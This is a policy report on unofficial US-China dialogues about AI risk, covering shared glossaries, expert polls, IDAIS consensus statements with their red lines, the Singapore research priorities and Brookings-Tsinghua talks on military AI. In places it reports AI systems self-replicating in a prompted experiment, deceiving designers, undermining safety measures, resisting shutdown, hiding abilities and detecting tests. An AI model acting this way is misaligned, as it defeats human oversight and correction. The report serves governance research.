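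The two teams in that dialogue have tried to address the problem by writing parallel glossaries, so that each side can see what the other means by a term without having to accept the definition. The work is slow. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that they proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and exchanged definitions of nine at a meeting in Munich in February 2025.

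The effort is worthwhile because the two sides can define the same term differently, as the entries on "loss of control" show. The American definition is a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it can deceive them or copy itself. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the legal scholar Li Qiang defines it as either a system's failure to operate according to human objectives or humans' inability to oversee it effectively and intervene. A delivery robot that keeps driving to the wrong address would meet the first half of Li's definition, but not the American one as long as somebody could switch it off.

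The Chinese entry also quotes Framework 2.0 on "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. If a terrorist gets weapons instructions from an AI model that is working as its developer intended, the Chinese term can cover the case, because society has lost control of the knowledge. American specialists would call it misuse. If a joint statement committed both sides to research on preventing loss of control, the Chinese side could fulfil it by filtering weapons data and the American side by studying deceptive models. Each could then reasonably complain that the other had worked on a different problem.

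Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law for deciding whether a state is responsible for an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and helps organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. A company that chooses an AI agent's goals and tools but doesn't approve each step would arguably have overall control of the agent but not effective control of its actions. The analogy is imperfect because the tests assign responsibility, whereas engineers want to know whether they can stop the system. But it gives lawyers and engineers on both sides a precise question to work on.

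Definitions can also narrow a topic by accident. In the American glossary, a risk is catastrophic only if it would do lasting harm to at least a fifth of a country's people, or put at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment out of use. A fifth of the American population is nearly 70 million people, so an engineered disease that killed one million Americans and left the infrastructure intact would fall far short. Talks limited to "catastrophic" misuse in this sense would exclude almost every attack a terrorist group could plausibly carry out.

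### Kimmel's poll

Kimmel surveyed 13 people. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six had taken part in Track II work on AI safety. They rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 on both feasibility (the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress) and value (the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

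Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about what was feasible. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding in 2024. The other was using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

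The gap has two obvious explanations, and the poll can't separate them. The former officials may know more about what goes wrong, because they have watched talks collapse over matters unrelated to the agenda. But people who choose to join unofficial (Track II) talks on AI safety are likely to think such talks can succeed, and they may also know more about which technical problems have become easier to solve. An organiser could reasonably use the officials' answers to judge political obstacles and the Track II participants' answers to judge whether there would be enough to talk about.

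When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- the risk that current or near-future models could enable CBRN threats, to which the poll added explosives
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk.

The first three overlap heavily. A terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen would fall under all of them, so their high scores may reflect one widely shared worry. Kimmel says the cluster exists because experts can discuss these threats in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align.

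With so few respondents, one person can change a result. If the seven former officials rated a topic's feasibility at 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the mean would be 2.86, just below the middle of the scale. If one of the people who answered 2 had answered 5 instead, the mean would be 3.29, in the optimistic half of the scale, although the median would still be 3. In the Track II group of six, the same change would raise the mean by half a point. Small differences in rank between topics therefore mean very little, but a gap that runs in the same direction across nearly all 12 topics is harder to attribute to one unusual respondent.

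The ranking can also depend on whether the two scores are added or multiplied. A topic rated 2 for feasibility and 5 for value ties with one rated 3 and 4 if the scores are added, since both total 7. If they are multiplied, the second topic ranks higher, with 12 against 10. Multiplying makes some sense, because a valuable topic with no chance of progress achieves nothing, but 1-to-5 ratings aren't exact enough to decide between topics with close scores.

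A more serious limitation is that the former officials were all American. Feasibility depends on Beijing as much as on Washington, and this half of the poll records what Americans believe Beijing would accept. Former Chinese officials might have rated open-source software lower if they suspected that joint work on its weaknesses would help American intelligence agencies. They might also have wanted different topics on the list.

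The poll doesn't independently confirm the document study either, because Kimmel took some of the 12 topics from Siddiqui and colleagues and others from news coverage of the planned government talks. Respondents could rank only those 12, and they preferred topics related to dangerous capabilities, where the 2024 documents overlapped only moderately. The documents overlapped most on subjects that sound less urgent. This supports the decision by Siddiqui and colleagues not to treat their grades as a ranking.

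Both groups were also rating topics for talks between governments. Low feasibility in those talks can be a reason to discuss a valuable topic in Track II, where experts can do preparatory work that officials aren't ready to take up. An organiser who chose only the top-rated topics might duplicate the official agenda and neglect the topics that most need unofficial attention.

### The topics that specialists propose

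Specialists in both countries have published their own lists of topics, most of them for the government talks that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026. They most often choose misuse by non-state actors, especially for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. She suggests that the two sides identify categories of critical infrastructure to protect and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, discuss how attackers can pick whichever country's model has the weakest safeguards, a practice called "safety arbitrage". This is a reason for common safety guidelines even if the governments don't trust each other. Chan also proposes sharing limited information about attempted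 misuse, such as examples of prompts and the kinds of people behind them.

American and Chinese members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have already worked together on the misuse of AI by non-state actors. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects their essays on whether the two countries could coordinate against it.

Communication about AI incidents has almost as much support. Chan wants a hotline, while Xiao would start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. In ITIF's *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro groups incident reporting with joint research and adversarial testing, and argues that the two countries don't need similar laws for any of them. Now that the governments have agreed to set up an incident channel, unofficial experts can work on the details, such as what counts as an incident and how quickly a company should report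 one.

Evaluation methods also appear on both countries' lists, despite IAPS's concern about revealing capabilities. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want each side to explain how it tests models before release for three dangers: cyberattacks, help with weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed exchanges on how to evaluate loss-of-control risks, test systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test, and build closed environments that contain them. China Daily is owned by the Chinese state, but its report on the event, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), includes the reservations of James Andrew Lewis, a former US negotiator. He rejected arms control as a framework at this stage because the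 two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the necessary data, and he preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines.

American experts disagree about whether the two governments should discuss restraint now. The Center for American Progress paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges them to discuss how fast the most advanced AI should develop. MacCarthy and Schonander think that even red lines should wait until the two sides have built some trust. Under their plan, each government would share what it has learned, without making its safety measures depend on what the other does. This would avoid haggling over linked commitments, but it would not address any danger that a country is unwilling to reduce unless its rival does the same.

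The Chinese lists are broader. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao proposes talks on loss of control, model errors and terrorist misuse, but also on employment, climate forecasting and the ethics of AI. Xiao's September essay adds the protection of children. She thinks social effects like these may be the least politically sensitive topics and the easiest ones on which the governments could show goodwill. American lists for these talks rarely include such topics, and MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly want a short, manageable list of risks. A session on children and chatbots would probably go smoothly and would give Chinese participants something they had asked for. But it would need different experts, because people who test models for biological risks would have little to contribute.

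The sources disagree more sharply about what to exclude. CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue* is a translation of a January 2024 essay by two Tsinghua researchers, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng. They expected more agreement on crime, terrorism and detecting AI-generated video than on military matters, and they included the misuse of export controls in the same list of areas for cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep both export controls and Chinese access to the most advanced American models out of the talks. They also advise Washington not to use the talks to press China to restrict its open models, so their exclusions aren't all in America's favour. Unlike most of the other lists, the one by Camp and Bachman, who work at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, puts official talks on military AI first.

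The agreement among these specialists is less impressive than the number of lists suggests. Many of them know one another through the same few dialogues, and they read the same things. Xiao borrows her categories from the International AI Safety Report, and analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, cite it too. People who publish topics for US-China talks also tend to want the talks to happen. Their lists are still a good guide to what a Track II meeting could discuss productively, since they would attend it.

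These areas of agreement don't necessarily show what either government wants. *AI Safety in China* cautions that the Chinese experts whose proposals it summarises don't speak for their government, although they help shape the debate there. Xiao observed in September 2026 that Beijing had not yet set out a clear public agenda for the talks, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed items.

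## What scientists' dialogues on loss of control agreed and left out

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are probably the fullest public record of what scientists from China and the West can agree on about loss of control. Four computer scientists founded the series in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The group has met five times, and participants signed a joint statement each time. The statements show how the agenda changed, but not which proposals some participants made and others rejected.

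### From a general warning to named red lines

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, about two weeks before Britain hosted its AI Safety Summit. The meeting covered extreme risk in general. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The 19 signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control altogether. They added that even systems that did what their designers wanted could destabilise existing institutions.

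Their remedies were more concrete than their warnings. They wanted governments to monitor large data centres and to register models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, but they gave no figure for that threshold. They asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They also called for "clear red lines" that would force a developer to shut down a system and all its copies, but did not say what those lines should be.

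Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed on five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. The signatories of the resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described these as a list to build on. A tester would still have a good deal to decide about each one.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | What a tester would still have to decide |
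|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Whether one approval covers every later copy |
| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | How much influence is undue for a system that manages money |
| Weapons | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons treaties | What to compare the system with, and how big an increase is substantial |
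| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious, and how much human help makes an attack no longer autonomous |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines | How often is "consistently", and how to catch a system that is good at it |

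Three of the five lines forbid an AI system from having an ability, even if it never uses it. This standard is strict because a model that is very good at programming will probably also be good at breaking into computers. The first line is looser than it looks, because a company would not cross it if its staff approved and assisted an AI system's work on its own successor, however quickly the successors improved.

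The signatories also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Each country would regulate its own developers, an international audit would check the regulations, and countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets.

### Assurance, verification and deceptive models

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was about how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, an account by FAR.AI, the research organisation that then ran the series. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds set below the red lines. For example, if a red line were a tripling of beginners' success at a dangerous task, the warning threshold might be a doubling. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. For models above it, developers would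 have to produce a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe.

The scientists also wanted national safety authorities to agree on incident reports and emergency plans, and independent researchers to develop ways of verifying what developers, and eventually states, claim about their AI. To make this possible, they asked governments to "carve out" safety research from their wider competition over AI. Incident reports are easier to separate from that competition than safety research that also improves the product.

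Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes the Venice text as the group's most substantive consensus so far, although the magazine belongs to the institute that hosted the meeting. The text is more detailed about procedures than the group's earlier statements, but vaguer about money. The group had previously called for a third of research budgets, whereas the Venice text proposes funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research. It also sets no thresholds.

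In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai to discuss deception, which had been only the last of the five red lines in Beijing. The signatories emphasised that some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that summer's World AI Conference, much of the Shanghai statement repeated earlier ones, but those had described the risks as largely in the future.

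IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the statement's three requests: safety assurance from developers, research into systems that are safe by design, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take. The wording had moved from abilities to actions. A ban on actions is more realistic, since developers are unlikely to give up a useful ability altogether, but it is harder to check. A test before release can show that a model is able to copy itself, but no test can show that it never will, particularly if the model can detect that it is being tested. The participants therefore asked for monitoring after release too.

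### The fifth meeting changed the subject

The group's next meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, was about misuse of AI by non-state actors, especially for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the meeting's statement in English and Chinese. Loss of control appears only near the end of the statement, as one of the later dangers that cyberattacks foreshadow.

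The London statement is the most specific of the series. Its signatories predicted that within a year non-state actors with few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had before. They wanted governments and developers to set out, in a legal agreement, capability thresholds that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release. They asked developers to give trusted defenders early access, check the identity of users of the most dangerous models, and remove high-risk biology from the training data of open-weight models. They also wanted governments to require DNA synthesis companies to screen every order.

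The signatories did not use the term "red line". In Beijing they had wanted no AI system to be able to launch seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Two years later they described systems that could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, and asked for time to repair the weaknesses before a wider release. Asking for a delay instead of a ban is a considerable retreat, though it is hard to ban an ability that several companies' models may already have.

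They also recommended that each leading country build its own capacity to test for these abilities. This avoids most of the danger that Guest and Williams saw in discussing offensive tests.

The English and Chinese versions of the London statement define non-state actors differently. The English version means individuals, criminal groups and "other non-governmental entities" that intend to misuse AI, while the Chinese version means actors without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks on contract for a ministry could be a non-state actor under the English definition but would not be one under the Chinese. The English version also puts the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives, and the Chinese at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference in figures is probably a slip, but the difference in definitions could become a dispute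 if the two governments ever used the text as a basis for cooperation against hackers.

### Which subjects the statements never mention

The Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London statements contain nothing about export controls, Taiwan, autonomous weapons or the use of AI in nuclear command. Only the London statement names the United States and China as countries with particular duties.

Several proposals nonetheless come close to the missing subjects. Denying market access to countries that fail an audit is a trade penalty, so the group was willing to discuss economic pressure as long as it applied to everyone. In Venice the participants suggested that devices on AI chips might one day help verify agreements, but they didn't say who should be allowed to buy the chips. The Beijing red lines on weapons and cyberattacks make no exception for governments. Taken literally, they would stop a national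 laboratory from using AI to design a better warhead and a military from building an autonomous cyberweapon, but the text doesn't spell this out, so nobody had to defend it.

Other groups have chosen broader agendas than the one IDAIS participants signed. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports seven areas for red lines that emerged from discussions in Athens. Besides loss of control, they include lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation, human rights, and children's safety. The specific red lines had notable support but not full consensus.

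Discussing a contentious subject doesn't always prevent agreement. Participants in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' digital-economy dialogue discussed semiconductors and still produced a consensus document in October 2025. But that series was in its eighth round, and its participants included former officials and people from industry, who had more reason than AI scientists to know about the chip trade.

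### Why loss of control suits talks between rivals

The main argument is that no government would benefit if an AI system escaped human direction. In July 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, told reporters that countries have different interests in AI but share an interest in preventing it from replacing humans (GMT8 Press, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2025). By contrast, a government might well want capabilities that make autonomous weapons or cyberattacks effective.

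The argument is sound about loss of control itself but not about the steps that lead to it. Like Stein's herders, each country may still prefer to press on with developing AI. Scientists can therefore agree quickly that nobody should lose control of AI but disagree about whether their countries should slow down to prevent it.

A second advantage is that participants can argue from published experiments without revealing anything secret. In December 2024, Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, one from the American company Meta and one from China's Alibaba, could make working copies of themselves. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The researchers had given the models suitable software and told them to copy themselves, so the experiment showed that they were able to do it, not whether they would do so unprompted. Scientists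 from any country could download the same models and check the results. Pan signed the Shanghai statement the following July.

People can also discuss loss of control without accusing either government. The Beijing red lines begin "No AI system should", which places the fault with a machine or its developer. Cyberattacks are more awkward to discuss because the United States and China regularly accuse each other of them. This may be why the London participants needed a definition of non-state actors.

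The remedies for loss of control are less neutral than the topic. Registering open-source copies, as the Ditchley signatories recommended, would place a heavier burden on countries whose companies publish their models, as many leading Chinese companies do. Tests for the most capable models would affect American companies first, because they usually reach a new level of capability earlier. Even if an organiser chooses loss of control because it offends nobody, national interests are likely to return when participants discuss remedies.

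### Were the participants already convinced?

Critics can object that these scientists agreed because the organisers had invited people who already feared losing control of AI, and there is a lot of truth in this. Three of the founders, Bengio, Russell and Yao, are well known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one of the earlier statements. Staff from several Chinese AI companies and the American company Anthropic signed statements, but nobody on the first four lists gave OpenAI, Google or Meta as their employer.

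The agreement is weak evidence of what AI scientists in general believe, let alone their governments. It is better evidence that people in both countries who worry about loss of control can agree on particular measures. That was not obvious in advance, because people who fear the same accident may still disagree about licensing, audits or open models.

Some evidence also points to concern outside the group. Zheng Nanning, an academic who briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025, did not sign any of the first four statements. Concordia AI reports that in July 2025 he warned that AI in charge of its own training might develop beyond human prediction and control. He hadn't previously spoken in public about the dangers of the most advanced AI. The group of signatories has also widened, and in Shanghai it included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology,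 a state-affiliated institute that advises on policy and helps set AI standards.

An organiser could learn more by inviting a few informed sceptics and recording where they disagreed. If a sceptic who thinks loss of control is unlikely still supports incident reporting, that is a stronger argument for incident reporting than another signature from Bengio. However, including sceptics might lead to a weaker joint statement or none.

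### Do officials care enough?

The other main objection is that officials in both capitals have more pressing worries, so agreement on loss of control will not lead to government action. The United Nations collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) first. Most other groups put safety first. At the meeting, a White House adviser emphasised AI adoption and economic growth.

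Those submissions came from many countries, and "safety" covers much more than loss of control, so they are an imperfect guide to the views of Washington and Beijing. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. When Chinese ministers met representatives of over 30 countries and international organisations at the 2025 Shanghai conference, the official account did not emphasise safety. In Kimmel's poll, the top answers were weapons and misuse by non-state actors, not loss of control.

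Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, the Chinese version of an essay for *Foreign Policy*, offers a partial reply by observing that China and the United States are beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety. However, her examples are the heads of AI companies such as Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, who can influence their governments but don't speak for them.

Unofficial talks are arguably most useful on subjects that officials have not yet taken up. Governments already discuss terrorism and cybercrime through many channels. Very few officials have had time to consider how one country could show another that its AI systems remain under control, and a crisis would be a bad time to start. This supports giving loss of control a regular place in scientists' dialogues, where participants can spend years on it. If the organisers want officials to act on the results within months, they should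 probably lead with misuse, as the London meeting did.

### The Singapore Consensus chose research instead

Scientists can also discuss what researchers should study, without asking governments for anything. Singapore's government took this approach when it brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries in April 2025. The resulting report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), covers only technical research and expressly excludes research on AI policy, so the participants did not have to take a position on licensing, market access or a new international body.

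A planning committee of eight, six of whom had signed IDAIS statements, based its draft on the International AI Safety Report and earlier lists of priorities by companies, governments and academics. Participants commented in several rounds, and the writers kept the points with broad support. They chose not to argue over vocabulary, so their glossary records how their report uses each term without claiming that its definitions are better than others. This saved them the slow work of the Brookings-Tsinghua glossaries, but people may have endorsed the same priority while understanding it differently.

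To pick areas that rivals could share, the drafters asked which results a developer would want its competitors to have out of self-interest. They compared AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but share safety information because a crash frightens passengers away from both. They reasoned that a serious AI accident would also harm everyone. Risk thresholds and some evaluations, for example, passed this test. A method that made one company's model more attractive to customers would fail, even if it also made the model safer.

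The aviation comparison is weak in one respect, because AI safety research can directly improve a rival's products, as Bucknall and colleagues warn, whereas Boeing gets little or no better at building aircraft when Airbus learns why an engine failed. The Singapore drafters relied on the same paper for their idea of mutual interest. Ben Bucknall contributed to the second edition of the Consensus, and his co-author Saad Siddiqui contributed to both editions. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and signed the IDAIS statements from Venice and Shanghai. Agreement between these sources is therefore less independent than it looks.

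*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed a second meeting in May 2026. The first edition's three parts covered assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release, with society's resilience to AI as a subsection of control. The second edition makes resilience a fourth part, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. This part includes research on responding to incidents and on monitoring the many AI systems in use.

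Contributors also gave more attention to open-weight models and to systems that resist testing or oversight. AI developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, including for safety tests, so the second edition calls for research into whether people can still verify that supervision. Loss of control thus remained a priority, but as a set of engineering problems that contributors could work on without agreeing how likely a catastrophe is.

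The 2025 edition said that certain safety advances gave little competitive edge. The second edition, from 2026, argues more broadly that research on managing AI's risks is often a mutual interest, apart from sensitive intellectual property. It also describes managing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest, since nobody can recall a model after its release. But the contributors from Chinese companies took part in a personal capacity, so their participation doesn't commit their employers to test open models for misuse before publishing them.

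The 2026 edition also addressed policy more directly. A new guide for policymakers sorts the research by problem, starting with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and also covers child safety and mental health. Contributors judged that the science on child safety was fairly mature and that the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt common standards. A companion report on AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, gives ten principles, such as limiting an agent's permissions and ensuring that people can interrupt it. It compares how the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union approach each one.

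This shift suggests that research priorities are a good first topic but may be too narrow in the long run. The contributors concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers also need stronger incentives to use them. A dialogue that discusses only research can do little to change those incentives.

### How much influence the dialogues had

Phrases from these dialogues also appear in official documents, but the dates rule out some claims that the dialogues influenced officials. The Ditchley signatories wanted governments to be able to shut down a dangerous AI system quickly. China's ambassador to the United Nations had asked for a "stop button" three months earlier, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American group that campaigns against the race to superintelligence.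 China's Foreign Ministry published its *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative), which called for AI to be more controllable, on 20 October 2023, the last day of the Ditchley meeting and eleven days before the scientists released their statement.

The scientists themselves may be the common source of those texts. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences briefed the UN Security Council at the session where the ambassador spoke, and signed the Ditchley statement in October. He helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association with Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua governance scholar who signed the next three statements. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association's creation as a pivotal moment for China's governance of advanced AI. These scientists can advise Beijing without IDAIS, so a similar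 phrase in an official text doesn't show that the meetings made a difference.

A shared phrase may also have different meanings. The Venice signatories called AI safety a global public good. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025) reproduces, described AI itself as a potential international public good. The Venice idea is a reason to pay for safety research together, while China's is mainly a reason to spread the technology to more countries.

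Sometimes officials and scientists respond to the same events. In September 2026, a Chinese standards body published version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models. The Shanghai signatories had warned about deception 14 months earlier. But the framework also discusses industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or hid their abilities, and its drafters could have learned of the risk from those reports instead of the Shanghai statement. Likewise, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) warns of threats to critical infrastructure three months after the London meeting did, but by then new AI models had alarmed cybersecurity experts around the world.

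The idea of red lines may have spread further. In September 2025, two months after the Shanghai meeting, some of the same people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines". In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named red lines as one of four priorities for AI governance, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. IDAIS probably helped make the term familiar, but it is also an ordinary diplomatic expression, and Guterres, who has long campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, may have meant different red lines.

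The clearest documentary trace of the Ditchley and Beijing statements is that *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, cites both. Somebody preparing an international report therefore at least knew of them, but this is not evidence that any government changed its policy.

Researchers have done more with the dialogues' ideas than governments have. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as self-replication, strategic deception and cyberattacks. In an accompanying report, researchers tested 18 leading models against those red lines and indicators. The framework appears to put the Beijing and Venice proposals into practice, and two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, but the influence probably ran in several directions.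 The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had suggested yellow and red lines in July 2024, after the Beijing meeting and two months before the Venice one, and the Venice participants acknowledged building on companies' existing safety policies.

Official commitments remain much weaker than the scientists' proposals. In February 2026, almost two years after the Beijing meeting, the United States, China and 84 other countries called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported that their declaration included no concrete commitments to regulate AI.

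Private meetings may have had more effect than the published statements, but outsiders can't easily tell. The organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, reports that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, though they may only have been polite. In July 2025 Hinton met Chen Jining, the Communist Party's leader in Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, and later met a vice minister of science. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, but the official accounts don't record which risks they discussed. Organisers who want better evidence could ask officials to let them publish the topics of such meetings while keeping the conversations private.

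## Talks that put military AI on the agenda

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's CISS have held a Track II dialogue on AI in national security since October 2019. Xiao and colleagues counted 14 rounds by June 2026, and the talks continued through a pandemic and two changes of American president. One of the experts' conclusions, that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, matches a later statement by Presidents Biden and Xi. By contrast, the scientists at the IDAIS meetings signed nothing about autonomous weapons or nuclear command, and Guest and colleagues advise organisers not to dwell on military uses.

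Other unofficial talks have covered military AI. Shanahan's group discussed how to test AI weapons and investigate accidents, and the Carnegie Endowment worked with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies on cyber threats to nuclear command. The rule against military topics therefore applies more to talks among AI scientists than to unofficial AI talks in general.

### Who takes part

The dialogue grew out of a conference session on AI in July 2019, after which Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue on the American side, gave the founders' reasons at a public event, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States* (2025). They feared that each country would build up military AI in response to the other without knowing the other's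 intentions, and that this could lead to a war neither wanted. They also hoped that norms agreed between the two leading AI powers would spread to other countries, as Meserole thought nuclear norms had.

The participants were suited to discussing military AI. Fu led the first meetings with John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden, later headed the American delegation. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese team, including two retired senior colonels and the director of a military law institute. Only one of the 17 runs an engineering laboratory. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

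### Making the subject small enough to discuss

Fu did not expect governments to agree on a total ban on AI weapons, so the teams looked for limits within existing law. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, describe four areas that the first three meetings covered:

- **Off-limits targets:** whether some targets or regions should be closed to AI-enabled weapons.
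- **Human oversight:** how human involvement and proportionate force could prevent unintended escalation.
- **Off-limits data:** what data militaries may use to train such weapons, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data.
- **Norms:** what the two countries should do to promote international rules.

Both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to keep force proportionate. They also agreed that such weapons need "appropriate human oversight or control". These agreements were modest, since the legal duties already applied to every weapon and each military can decide for itself what counts as "appropriate". The Chinese experts also suggested a more specific scale of five levels of weapon autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated. Fu and Allen announced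 no agreed list of forbidden targets or data.

The agreements published in 2020 do not mention nuclear command, but by April 2024 the teams shared an understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. This understanding covers a very narrow part of military AI, leaving out conventional weapons and the software that warns of an attack or recommends a response.

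Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos explaining how it understood a topic. Meserole thought the memos on how AI fails were among the most useful. If Americans believe that Chinese engineers don't understand these failures and will field unsafe systems, they have a reason to cut corners themselves, and the same is true of the Chinese if they doubt American engineers. The memos gave each team evidence that the other understood the problem. The teams could also write them without revealing secrets, because researchers publish widely on how machine learning fails.

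The teams' parallel glossaries began with military terms. By February 2023 CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and they had jointly interpreted 25. A year later in Munich they discussed the first six, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", by comparing definitions that their governments' agencies had published. Because the definitions were already public, participants could explain them without revealing secrets. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the terminology group, said the purpose of discussing "meaningful human control" was to find out why the two sides understood it differently. Xiao Qian was encouraged that the five recognised nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of work.

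Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios for the dialogue. The early ones were short and covered subjects such as the accidental use of an AI-enabled weapon, disinformation, and AI in a nuclear crisis. She wrote them so that nobody could tell whether China or the United States had caused the accident. When the group could meet in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two delegations also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found that the differences between their scenarios showed what each side feared most.

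This design favours agreement, because neither country wants an accident. Players would have much less in common in a blockade scenario, where one side wants its AI to find ships that the other wants to hide. Schneider acknowledged choosing games that emphasised shared dangers, though she said they also exposed disagreements.

### Keeping away from current deployments

The participants' published accounts mention no rule against discussing weapons that either country has already deployed, but their methods steer discussion away from such weapons. When a journalist asked in January 2025 how the two militaries' use of AI differed, Schneider replied that nobody on the panel or in the dialogue could speak for either military. She added that the United States had published policies on military AI and that the Americans were still waiting for comparable Chinese ones.

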